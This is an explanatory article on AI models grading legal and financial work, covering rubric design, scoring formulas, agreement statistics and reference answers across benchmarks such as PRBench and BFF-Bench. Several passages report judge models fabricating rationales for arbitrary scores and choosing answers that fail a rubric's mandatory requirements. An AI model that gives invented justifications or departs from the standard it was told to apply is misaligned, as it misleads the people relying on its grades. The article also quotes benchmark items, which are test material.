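# Using AI models to grade legal arguments and financial plans

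## How one AI model grades another's professional work

AI models now draft legal memos, investment analyses and retirement plans, and other AI models grade the drafts. A model judge is an AI model that receives an answer and an instruction to grade it. Researchers call this method "LLM-as-a-judge", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. They use it mostly in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, and some have tried it on law students' exam papers. The judge replaces a lawyer or finance professional who would otherwise read every answer, so anyone who relies on its grades needs to know how it reaches them and how often a qualified reader would agree.

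### Why no answer key exists

A few lines of code can mark a multiple-choice question because it has one correct option, but a legal memo has no single correct answer. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of ways to grade legal writing, calls an answer "open-text" when the writer applies law to facts in free prose and no key could list every acceptable version. Two competent lawyers may read the same file and disagree about whether the client should settle or sue. Similarly, one financial adviser may tell a couple to work two more years while another tells them to retire now and move to a smaller house, and both plans may suit them. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, write that a single reference answer is a poor way to judge most of the output of AI systems in banks. A response may be correct but incomplete, or concise because it leaves out the risks.

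Converting the work to multiple-choice questions changes which skill is tested. Nagl cites an experiment in which GPT-4's help raised law students' results by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but did not improve their essays. The format can also overstate a model's ability. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich and gave models the same multiple-choice questions with different numbers of options. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 69% of the time with four options and 36% with thirty-two. Some of its correct answers with four options came from guessing and from wrong options that were easy to rule out.

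The grader also has to check the reasoning behind the conclusion. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 law and finance tasks from 182 professionals and found that models often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "spurious reasoning" for a right answer reached through flawed steps. This matters to a client because a memo that predicts the right outcome under the wrong statute may fail when opposing counsel reads it, and a savings target that is right only because two errors cancel out will go wrong as soon as one of the inputs changes. In legal answers, fluent prose can also hide irrelevant or invented citations, which *LegalScope* (2026) lists among the reasons for expert review.

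Experts can catch all this, but slowly. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of finance, consulting, physics and chemistry tasks, each expert spent 10 to 20 hours on a single task, including writing the question, writing the criteria and marking three model answers. With a model judge, people still have to do most of this work, because someone has to set the standard, but they don't have to mark the answers of each new model. PRBench has 19,356 criteria, and Akyürek and colleagues ran each evaluation three times, which makes about 58,000 verdicts per model. At a minute each, an expert would need about 970 hours. Wang and colleagues put the cost of running *ProfBench* with OpenAI's o3 model at $12.

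### One grading call, from task to number

A question from PRBench shows the steps. It concerns a bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which compares the assets the bank can quickly turn into cash with the withdrawals and payments it would face over 30 days of stress, and the bank must hold enough of these assets to cover them. The user asks how to keep the ratio above the legal minimum, without a forced sale of assets, after two shocks. The extra yield that investors demand on government bonds has risen by 1.5 percentage points, which lowers the bonds' market value, and lenders now want 10% more excess collateral. The model being tested then writes an answer, typically in several paragraphs with headings and lists.

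The standard in PRBench is a rubric, a list of criteria with points that an expert wrote before grading began. One criterion gives 10 points for the correct formula for the ratio, another gives 10 for at least three numerical early-warning triggers, and a third gives 7 for calling for secured borrowing that the bank has arranged in advance. In other benchmarks the standard is a reference answer, an expert's own solution that the judge compares with the answer being graded. LEXam uses the professors' model answers this way.

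The judge's prompt can then be very short. Wang and colleagues give it the answer, the words "Evaluate whether the response above satisfies this criterion", the text of one criterion, and an instruction to reply only Yes or No. They leave out the original task because their experts wrote each criterion to make sense without it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, asking for True or False did 2.2% worse than asking for Yes or No, and asking for 1 or 0 did 4.5% worse. Longer prompts that told the model it was an expert grader, or told it to examine the solution from every angle, cost more and did not improve the grading.

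The judge gives a yes or no verdict on each criterion. Some judges reply with only that word, while reasoning models first work through the answer at length. Wang and colleagues allowed them up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) for this. Many designs also require the judge to give reasons that a person can inspect. Nagl recommends that the judge quote the passage that earns each credit and that a program confirm the quotation appears in the answer. The program confirms only that the passage exists, so whether it meets the criterion is still a matter of judgement. Payzun and colleagues warn that judges sometimes fabricate a rationale for an arbitrary score, and they advise treating the stated reasons as evidence, not as truth.

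Last comes arithmetic, which ordinary code can do. Akyürek and colleagues divide the points an answer has earned by the positive points available:

score = (sum of weights of criteria marked yes) / (sum of positive weights)

A shortened rubric with four of the bank question's 10-point criteria and two of its 7-point criteria would total 54 points. If the judge marks three of the 10-point criteria and one of the 7-point criteria as met, the answer scores 37/54, or 0.69. Some criteria describe errors and carry negative weights, so meeting one of them lowers the score. A model's result on the benchmark is its average score over all tasks.

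Rubrics are one of three common formats. A judge can instead give the whole answer a single score, perhaps from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same task and picks the better one, and many such choices together produce a ranking. A judge can also combine formats, for example by using a rubric to compare two answers.

### From counting words to expert rubrics

For most of the 2000s and 2010s, before AI models were used as judges, researchers automatically scored a generated text by how closely it resembled a human-written one. ROUGE, a family of measures from 2004, counts the words or word sequences that the two texts share. BERTScore, from 2020, compares word meanings numerically instead of counting exact matches.

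Measures of word overlap struggle with law. Suppose the reference answer reads "The claim is time-barred." An answer that reads "The claim is not time-barred" contains every word of the reference but reaches the opposite conclusion. "The limitation period expired before she sued" is correct but shares only the word "the" with the reference. Fan and colleagues rejected overlap measures for LEXam because the amount of overlap does not reliably show whether the legal reasoning is correct.

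Measured agreement between automatic and expert scores is mostly poor, but the evidence is thinner than its frequent citation suggests. Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Legal Case Document Summarization*, had law experts rate 35 summaries of court cases, five from each of seven summarising programs. For each program they correlated the experts' scores with the automatic ones, then combined the seven results. Nagl reports correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 for ROUGE and 0.07 for BERTScore, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. Correlations over five documents are very noisy, even after averaging. *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024) reports much higher rank correlations on legal documents, 0.6 to 0.8 for two versions of ROUGE, but they are not statistically significant, so chance could account for them.

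Nagl's review also contains evidence that is more damaging to ROUGE, because it concerns errors that lawyers care about. In one study of case-law analyses, the model with the highest ROUGE score also produced the most unsupported citations. In another, on press releases from German courts, experts gave very different ranks to systems with nearly identical ROUGE scores.

General-purpose model judges arrived in 2023, when MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena (Zheng and colleagues) and G-Eval (Liu and colleagues) showed that GPT-4 could grade open-ended answers in fair agreement with people. These judges graded broad qualities such as helpfulness or coherence, which apply to any text but turned out to be weak guides in law. Nagl reports that a correctness judge in the style of G-Eval correlated with legal experts at only 0.02 to 0.08, and that open models grading German criminal-law papers without a sample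 solution or rubric had correlations near zero.

The current grading design, in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and a model checks answers against it, spread from medicine. In 2025 Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench, with 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria specific to them. On the 34 criteria that physicians had settled by consensus, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Later that year, Akyürek and colleagues applied HealthBench's scoring method to law and finance. Legal benchmarks have since converged on this design, but they still differ in how they calculate scores. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, gives an answer no credit unless it passes as a whole.

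### Measuring agreement

Researchers check an AI judge by comparing its grades with experts' grades for the same answers. They report the comparison using several statistics, and the same grades can look good on one and mediocre on another.

Correlation measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores a constant difference in severity. Nagl points out that a judge's grades could correlate perfectly with an examiner's even if every grade were three points too high. The answers would be ranked in the same order, but some that should fail would pass.

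Cohen's kappa suits yes-or-no verdicts. It removes the agreement that chance alone would produce, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose a judge and an expert each rule on 100 criteria:

| | Expert: yes | Expert: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: yes** | 60 | 10 |
| **Judge: no** | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 of 100, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each says yes 70% of the time. If they handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say yes on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of the criteria and both would say no on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

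kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

The judge's agreement with the expert is about halfway between chance and perfect. Correcting for chance matters because a judge that marked every criterion as met would match this expert on 70 of 100 criteria but have a kappa of 0.

Kappa has a drawback too, because it depends on how common each verdict is. If the graders still agree on 80% of criteria, but both say yes on 78 and no on only 2, with the other 20 split as before, chance agreement rises to 0.79 and kappa falls to about 0.05. This makes kappas hard to compare between benchmarks with very different shares of yes verdicts. As a rough reference point for law and finance, Akyürek and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.60 between their chosen judge, o4-mini, and two experts, and 0.59 between the experts.

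Grades on a scale need a measure that accounts for the size of each disagreement, because a 6 against a 7 is a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three grades counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Unlike correlation, it also falls when one grader is harsher than the other. The grades of the three legal experts who marked the same 50 answers for LEXam had an average correlation of 0.70 and an average quadratic weighted kappa of 0.49. The experts tended to rank the answers similarly but differed in how harshly they marked or how much of the scale they used. Their grades differed by an average of 1.95 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

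The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from the graders or noise. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The correlation was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17, because averaging largely cancels out individual quirks. Matching a panel's average is therefore a different test for an AI judge than matching a single expert, and a published figure means little unless the reader knows which test it describes.

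### Reliability and validity

A grade is reliable if a second run of the same judge, or another grader, gives the same answer the same grade. It is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. ROUGE is perfectly reliable across repeated runs, since the same two texts always produce the same score. Its only problem on legal text was validity.

Model judges can lack both consistency and accuracy, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 three times as a judge and found that its overall agreement with expert labels varied by no more than 0.2%. Individual verdicts could still have changed between runs and cancelled out, and the judge may have disagreed with the experts on the same cases each time. Nagl describes Magis-Bench, a benchmark built on Brazilian magistrate exams, whose model judges ranked the candidates almost identically,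 at 0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The study had no human grades for comparison, and judges that made the same mistakes could agree just as closely.

Agreement with experts is better evidence, but it does not prove validity either. Human graders of law exams give higher marks to longer answers and legible handwriting, and an AI judge that learned to imitate their legal judgement could also learn to favour longer answers. Nagl notes that computer scientists usually treat an automatic grade as a prediction of the human grade and test how close it is, whereas examination law treats a grade as the application of a stated standard, which the examiner must be able to justify to the candidate. Under the legal view, an AI judge that gives the same grade as an expert for the wrong reasons has still graded badly.

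Whether a judge's grades are valid also depends on how they are used. A judge that scores all work slightly too high can still rank ten models correctly, but it may pass a legal memo that isn't fit to send.

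## Writing a rubric and computing a score

A model judge checks only the criteria in its rubric, so a grade can be no better than those criteria. PRBench shows in detail how experts write them. Scale AI, which supplies training and test data for AI models, released PRBench in November 2025. Akyürek and colleagues believe it is the largest public set of rubrics for law and finance. Its 182 contributors are legal professionals with a law degree and finance professionals with a master's degree, a CFA (Chartered Financial Analyst) qualification or at least six years of experience. They wrote 500 legal and 600 financial tasks, using questions that they or their clients had faced, and gave each task a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria.

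### Writing and checking a criterion

In one legal task, a police officer in New Hampshire searches a house without a warrant while the owner records the officer on a smartphone. The officer arrests the owner in the driveway, and the owner faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. The owner's lawyer asks for the best defence before trial. The rubric gives 10 points for stating that people have a constitutional right to record police officers at work in public. It gives 9 for arguing that the court should dismiss an indictment that doesn't allege that the defendant acted knowingly, and 3 for suggesting that the lawyer show these arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion. An answer loses points if it mentions *State v. Gerring*, which the rubric lists as detrimental.

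PRBench required its contributors to write criteria that each test exactly one thing. Most readers should agree on whether an answer meets a criterion, and the criterion must include everything a grader needs. "The response cites the leading case" would fail this last rule because the grader would have to know which case that is, so the actual criterion names *Glik v. Cunniffe* and gives the citation. Together, the criteria should cover everything in a perfect answer without counting any point twice.

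Self-contained criteria let a weak model grade a stronger one. PRBench's judge, o4-mini, scores only 38 out of 100 when it answers the legal tasks itself, but checking whether an answer names *Glik* doesn't require knowledge of New Hampshire law. Criteria that call for interpretation, such as whether an answer "infers" that a driveway is visible to the public, help the judge less.

The published samples don't always follow the rules. One criterion in the bank-liquidity rubric gives 10 points for stating "all 4" steps in a list, so an answer that states three earns none of those points. In the wiretapping rubric, three criteria worth 8 points each concern the officer's lack of a reasonable expectation of privacy, so one sentence covering both the house and the driveway could earn most or all of the 24 points.

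After the author finished a task, a second expert in the field reviewed and edited it, and an automated check looked for criteria that broke the rules. Other experts then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a short reason. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. At that rate, a typical legal rubric of 17 criteria contains about one that a colleague would dispute. The experts judged only the criteria they were given, so the figure doesn't show that the rubrics are complete. Having two experts independently write rubrics for the same task would have been a harder test.

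### From verdicts to a score

PRBench's main score, the raw score, is the one worked out earlier for the bank question: the net points an answer earns (E) divided by the sum of the positive weights (P). Akyürek and colleagues also define a normalised score, which takes account of the sum of the negative weights (N):

normalised score = (E − N) / (P − N)

Suppose a rubric has four criteria, worth +10, +6, +3 and −8, and an answer meets all of them except the +6. Because it also meets the −8 criterion, it contains the error that this criterion describes. So E = 10 + 3 − 8 = 5, P = 19 and N = −8. The raw score is 5/19 = 0.26, and the normalised score is 13/27 = 0.48. The same rubric gives other answers these scores:

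| Answer | Raw score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets +10, +6 and +3, no error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets +10 and +3, no error | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Meets +10 and +3, with the error | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Blank page | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The error and nothing else | −0.42 | 0.00 |

Normalising has the same effect as replacing "makes the error, −8" with "avoids the error, +8". A blank page therefore earns 0.30, because it makes no errors. Akyürek and colleagues use the raw score for their main results and the normalised score to compare categories such as legal accuracy or handling of uncertainty. In some tasks, a category has only negative criteria, so the raw score has no positive points to divide by. If a rubric's author rewrites a penalty for an error as a reward for avoiding it, the raw score changes but the normalised score stays the same.

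If a model's average raw score is negative, PRBench clips it to zero. This hides how bad a very bad model is, since averages of −0.05 and −0.40 would both appear as 0, but no model on the current legal leaderboard is close to a negative average. Clipping each answer separately would hide much more, because a harmful answer with a negative score would count the same as a blank one. A model that scores 0.80 on one task and −0.42 on another averages 0.19, but it would average 0.40 if the second score were clipped to zero first.

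In Akyürek and colleagues' software, the judge supplies only the verdicts, and a script calculates the score. Judges that make the overall decision themselves don't reliably follow the rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave judges rubrics written by people and asked them to pick the better of two answers. One judge wrote that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its "better diagnosis/explanation". Another found that both answers failed a mandatory requirement and picked the one that met more of the remaining items. A script applies the same weights every time, and if an expert later overturns a verdict, anyone can recompute the score.

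### The judge check and the 2025 scores

To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had three models and two experts grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks. The kappas of about 0.60 and 0.59 mentioned earlier come from this check and show that o4-mini agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did. GPT-4.1 did equally well but cost more, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.535. Scale AI reports agreement of 80.2% between o4-mini and experts and 79.6% between experts. At that rate, the judge and an expert would typically differ on three or four criteria in a rubric of 17. Some of these differences cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but a lawyer who wants a grade for one memo doesn't benefit from that averaging. The check pooled all the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the judge does better in law or in finance.

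The best scores in the PRBench paper, which date from 2025, were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of the tasks, the best were 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law. GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro led each time. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led Scale AI's legal leaderboard with 61.2 out of 100, and o4-mini was still the judge.

Newer models don't always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1, below the 49.0 scored by the company's GPT-5 from the year before. A model may know more law and still lose points if its answers leave out items that the rubric lists. Longer answers don't always earn more points either. In 2025, the three models with the longest answers wrote almost twice as much as the highest-scoring models but scored lower.

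### One broad question or many narrow ones

Chen and colleagues distinguish rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric calls for one overall judgement, an analytic rubric has separate scores for several dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a minimal yes-or-no question. Atomic criteria make it easy to see why an answer lost points, but they can require many more calls to the judge. PRBench, for example, makes a separate judgement for every criterion.

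It isn't clear that separate calls improve the grades. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a model to grade open-ended work. Each was tested on school essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and replies to harmful requests, all with expert grades. The biology set is the closest to PRBench, because experts had written a list of 1 to 22 required items for each of its 48 questions. The judge received either the whole rubric in one call or one item per call. The table shows the average distance from the experts' scores (lower is better), rescaled so that different grading scales can be compared.

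| Judge | Whole rubric in one call | One item per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |

The larger models did slightly better when they graded all the rubric items in one call, and the smaller ones did better with one item at a time. With only 48 answers, most of these gaps could be noise, although Claude 3.5 Haiku's gap is hard to dismiss as noise. Dev and colleagues recommend a single call as the default, partly because it is cheaper. In a small pilot on the essays, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric came closer to the experts' grades than three non-experts did, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

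For the essays and the harmful requests, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini split a general scoring guide into weighted subcriteria, which raised the error for all five judges on both sets. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the error rose only from 0.134 to 0.136 on essays, but from 0.10 to 0.24 on harmful requests. So detailed criteria can work when experts write them for the task, but a model can lose some of a general standard's meaning when it breaks the standard into parts. The study is a limited guide to law and finance because it included no tasks from either field, and its judges were older models that did not reason at length before answering.

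How many criteria a rubric needs depends on their quality and on what the grade is for. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash picked the better of two answers 75.4% of the time with two human-written criteria per task and 85.3% of the time with eight. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) argues for using no more criteria than necessary, because each one adds cost and another chance for the judge to err. It also recommends dropping any criterion that all current models pass. That makes sense for ranking models, but a law firm checking a memo should keep the easy criteria, because a wrong filing deadline is dangerous even if models almost never make that mistake.

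Yes-or-no criteria also give no partial credit. The criterion for the bank-liquidity question requires three early-warning triggers, so an answer with two earns the same as an answer with none. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such checks favour what a judge can verify over nuance. One remedy is to divide a judgement into its parts. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) is a system that generates rubrics for financial research. Its rubrics give separate points for a conclusion, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. For numbers, they state the accepted value and how far an answer may deviate from it.

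Graded scales can also work. With a single rubric and a scale of 1 to 6, the judges in the RAND study graded essays with an average error of 0.12 to 0.14. The study didn't include legal memos, so it doesn't show which format suits them. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, lets an author mix criterion types in one rubric, and its tests found judge failures specific to particular criteria. A judge can therefore regularly get one criterion wrong even when overall agreement is good.

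### Weights and errors that should sink an answer

PRBench's contributors first assigned each criterion one of six importance levels and then chose a weight within that level's range. "Critically important" criteria get 8 to 10 points, and an answer that misses one fails to address the question adequately. Important ones get 4 to 7, and optional improvements get 1 to 3. Negative weights follow the same pattern, down to −10 for errors that make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical. Choosing the level first is meant to make the weights more consistent.

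Other rubrics use different scales. Tkachenko and colleagues use 5, 3 and 1. Lee and colleagues first divide 100 points equally among the parts of the request, before the model has researched any of them, so that its findings cannot influence the weights. A later review may move points, but more than half must stay with what the client asked for or specified. In a rubric about the debt of the retailer QVC, the review raised the weight of each of the two requested debt ratios from 25 to 30 points and cut the weight of a figure used to calculate them from 25 to 15.

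In all of these schemes, good points can make up for bad ones. The positive weights in PRBench's bank-liquidity rubric add up to 124. If the rubric also had a criterion that subtracted 10 for a critical error, an answer that made the error but met every positive criterion would score 114/124, or 0.92. Such an answer is fundamentally invalid by PRBench's definition, yet it would score far above every model's average on the benchmark. Missing a critically important point lowers the score equally little. A larger penalty would help, but as long as the score is a sum, enough minor good points can outweigh any fixed penalty.

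A rubric can instead use a gate, a criterion that fails the whole answer if it isn't met, however many other points the answer earns. Legal Research Bench goes furthest, giving no credit unless the answer passes as a whole. Zhang and colleagues also suggest separating hard requirements from soft ones, because judges tended to let one offset the other.

Gates make each verdict matter much more, including the wrong ones. If a judge wrongly fails a sound answer on 5% of gate criteria, and its mistakes are independent, a rubric with five gates would reject about 23% of sound answers. It therefore makes sense to reserve gates for a few errors that are easy to recognise, such as an invented case or a missed limitation period, and to have a person check each failure. A firm can also report the gate result next to the score, so that a reader can see that a memo covers 90% of the points but should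 not be sent.

### Rubrics written by models

Writing rubrics takes a lot of expert time. At ProfBench's rate of 10 to 20 hours per task, a benchmark with as many tasks as PRBench would take 11,000 to 22,000 hours. Financial rubrics also go out of date, because a new company filing can change the correct figure. Developers therefore have good reason to let models write the criteria.

Simply asking a model for a rubric gives poor results on hard cases. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers to general questions, many of them about coding and science, and had judges pick the better answer in each pair. Each judge worked without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with one written by people who had not seen the answers. These are the results for four of the seven judges, where guessing would give 50%:

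| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Human rubrics were better than generated ones by 22 to 28 percentage points across all seven judges. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method produced matched no human criterion. Sampling more rubrics or revising them repeatedly did not close the gap.

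One question, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", gave no interest rate. A financial adviser would see the problem immediately, because the savings depend on the rate. The human rubric required an answer to point out the omission and ask for the rate, but the rubric the model wrote checked the arithmetic, as if the question could be answered as it stood. With the model's rubric, the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%.

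The gap is probably smaller in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. They also didn't test legal or financial work specifically. Still, other studies have found problems with rubrics that models write or revise. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics for health questions captured some of the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria that people had written. Giving the model examples of rubrics for similar questions helped. In the RAND study, having a model refine an existing rubric made little difference to GPT-4.1's grading of essays but raised its error on harmful requests from 0.10 to 0.44.

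More elaborate methods do better. Tkachenko and colleagues generate five draft rubrics and test them on sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model. They keep the draft whose criteria best separate the two models' answers, add missing requirements, and delete criteria that the weaker model passes clearly more often than the stronger one. On five benchmarks, including PRBench, the resulting scores aligned with the human standard 9% better than those of the best competing generator. This result doesn't show that the rubrics were as good as the experts', because it only compares generators. The method also assumes that the stronger model gives better answers. If the stronger model often makes a mistake that the weaker one avoids, the method could delete a criterion that catches it.

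*FinAutoRubric*, published in September 2026, addresses a problem specific to finance, where a useful criterion often has to state the correct figure. Experts write general guidance once, including which evidence counts and how to allocate points. For each new question, one model researches the expected values using only sources available by a set date. A model from a different company then reopens the sources and recalculates the values. Code enforces the rules and sends a draft to a person if it keeps failing.

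Lee and colleagues compared generated rubrics with expert rubrics on three financial benchmarks by grading the same answers with both. Kendall's tau measures how similarly the two rubrics rank the answers, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The score gap is the average difference between their scores in percentage points. The last two columns show the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric matched, including the expected value.

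| Benchmark | Kendall's tau | Score gap | Criteria matched | Matched by a single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 0.62 | 19.0 | 60.8% | 32.5% |
| FrontierFinance | 0.51 | 22.2 | 40.7% | 32.9% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 0.68 | 19.2 | 80.8% | 46.4% |

The difference came from the values stated in the criteria. When a generated criterion only had to require the same information as an expert criterion, whatever value it stated, the competing generators covered 47% to 95% of the expert criteria. One of them, Qworld, beat *FinAutoRubric* on this looser count, but its rankings of the answers agreed least with the experts' rankings on all three benchmarks. A criterion that only checks whether an answer states the company's debt ratio will pass an answer that gives the wrong ratio.

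A gap of about 20 points is large enough that a pass mark set with an expert rubric can't be reused with a generated one, even where the two rank answers similarly. On ranking, *FinAutoRubric* had a convincing lead over most competitors only on BigFinanceBench. On the other two benchmarks, the difference between it and the best alternative was within the noise, and on FrontierFinance another generator was slightly ahead.

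Lee and colleagues also confirmed errors in some of the expert rubrics. They asked three analysts, without telling them which was which, to choose between the expert and generated rubrics for 45 questions. Of the 135 choices, 107 favoured the generated rubric, 21 favoured the expert one, and 7 were ties. This is encouraging, but the analysts were the developers' own staff, and the two kinds of rubric used visibly different point formats. The analysts also disagreed about how detailed a rubric should be. Two mostly preferred the expert rubric where the generated one scored more intermediate steps, while the third preferred it where the generated one scored fewer.

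Each of these rubrics can take up to 110 minutes of model time to generate. That is still far less than ten hours of an expert's time, and a firm can repeat the process when new figures come out.

Experts and models can also write rubrics together. For *Xpertbench* (2026), which includes 215 legal and 244 financial tasks, ByteDance's Seed team had a model draft each rubric from the task and an expert's answer. An expert then developed the detailed criteria and set the weights, and at least one more expert reviewed every line. Senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. When starting from a draft, an expert may correct the listed criteria without noticing that an important one is missing. In the savings example, the rubric would have rewarded the wrong answer even if every check of the arithmetic had been accurate. An expert who lists the essential requirements before reading the draft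 is less likely to miss such a gap.

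## Giving the judge reference answers, documents and tools

If a rubric doesn't state the correct figure or case, the judge has to find it. An expert's answer, source documents, a calculator and a requirement to quote the answer being graded can each help, but each leaves something unchecked.

### Can a judge grade a question it cannot answer?

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote the questions and a full worked answer to each, which took about an hour per question.

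In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The question asks how the lease affects her 2023 accounts. The accounting standard IFRS 16 lets her spread the cost of low-value items such as telephones evenly over the lease. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. She has paid only $3,000 of this, so she records the other $4,875 as owed. A judge that confuses the expense with the cash paid would accept $3,000 and reject the correct answer of $7,875.

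Six AI models answered these questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, giving 1,200 answers, 960 of them to BFF-Bench. Each answer received three human marks, and a single wrong step failed it. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the rest as correct or incorrect, using no reference answer, their own answer, or the expert's. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human verdicts.

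| Judge | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

A second test used 604 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. The judge had to pick the correct one. The next table separates the questions the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had failed.

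| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, its own answer | Failed, expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged answers well when it could answer the question itself and poorly when it couldn't. Giving it its own answer as a reference made it worse on the questions it had failed, because that answer was wrong. Those questions were probably harder for every model, but difficulty explains little of the gap, since using the expert's answer as the reference raised GPT-4o's kappa to 0.83 on the same pairs.

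Part of the improvement comes from the study's design. The human markers also had the expert's answer and were told to grade as if it were correct, so a judge given that answer was grading against the same standard. This matters less for BFF-Bench, which uses questions chosen for having one clear answer, than it would for a legal memo.

All five judges date from 2024. Current models would fail fewer of these questions, but a benchmark that is hard for new models will also contain questions that a new judge can't answer. Repeating BFF-Bench with 2026 judges would show how much the problem has shrunk. The closest evidence is from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 graded 200 responses without references and matched the human labels on only 56% of them, when guessing would score about 50%. The margin of error was about 7 points, and the responses weren't specifically about finance.

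### When the reference misleads the judge

Judges do worse with a wrong reference answer than with none. Krumdick and colleagues edited the experts' answers so that they looked similar but reached a false result. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' kappa was 0.21 with the false references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with the expert's answer. The researchers also found unintended errors in the reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench. Of the 40 they checked, 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

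A model can write the reference answers, as long as they are correct. Using GPT-4o's answers as references gave a kappa of 0.61 once people had confirmed them. A firm can therefore let a model draft the references and pay experts to check them. Experts still have to supply the answers to questions the model gets wrong, which are the ones where the judge most needs help.

Judges don't always follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct references for short factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference they were given. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected answers that matched the new reference exactly. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with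 what the judge had learned in training.

A judge should overrule a reference answer that is wrong, but not one that reflects a change in the facts since the judge was trained. Suppose a legislature shortens a limitation period from six years to three after the judge's training ends. An expert's reference answer uses three years, but the judge may still grade by the old law. Lee and colleagues call this failure a fundamental limitation of model judges, but their results suggest that newer judges mostly avoid it. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the main tests. Reasoning also helped. One Qwen model lost 49 points on the science questions without reasoning, while a version that reasoned first lost 14.

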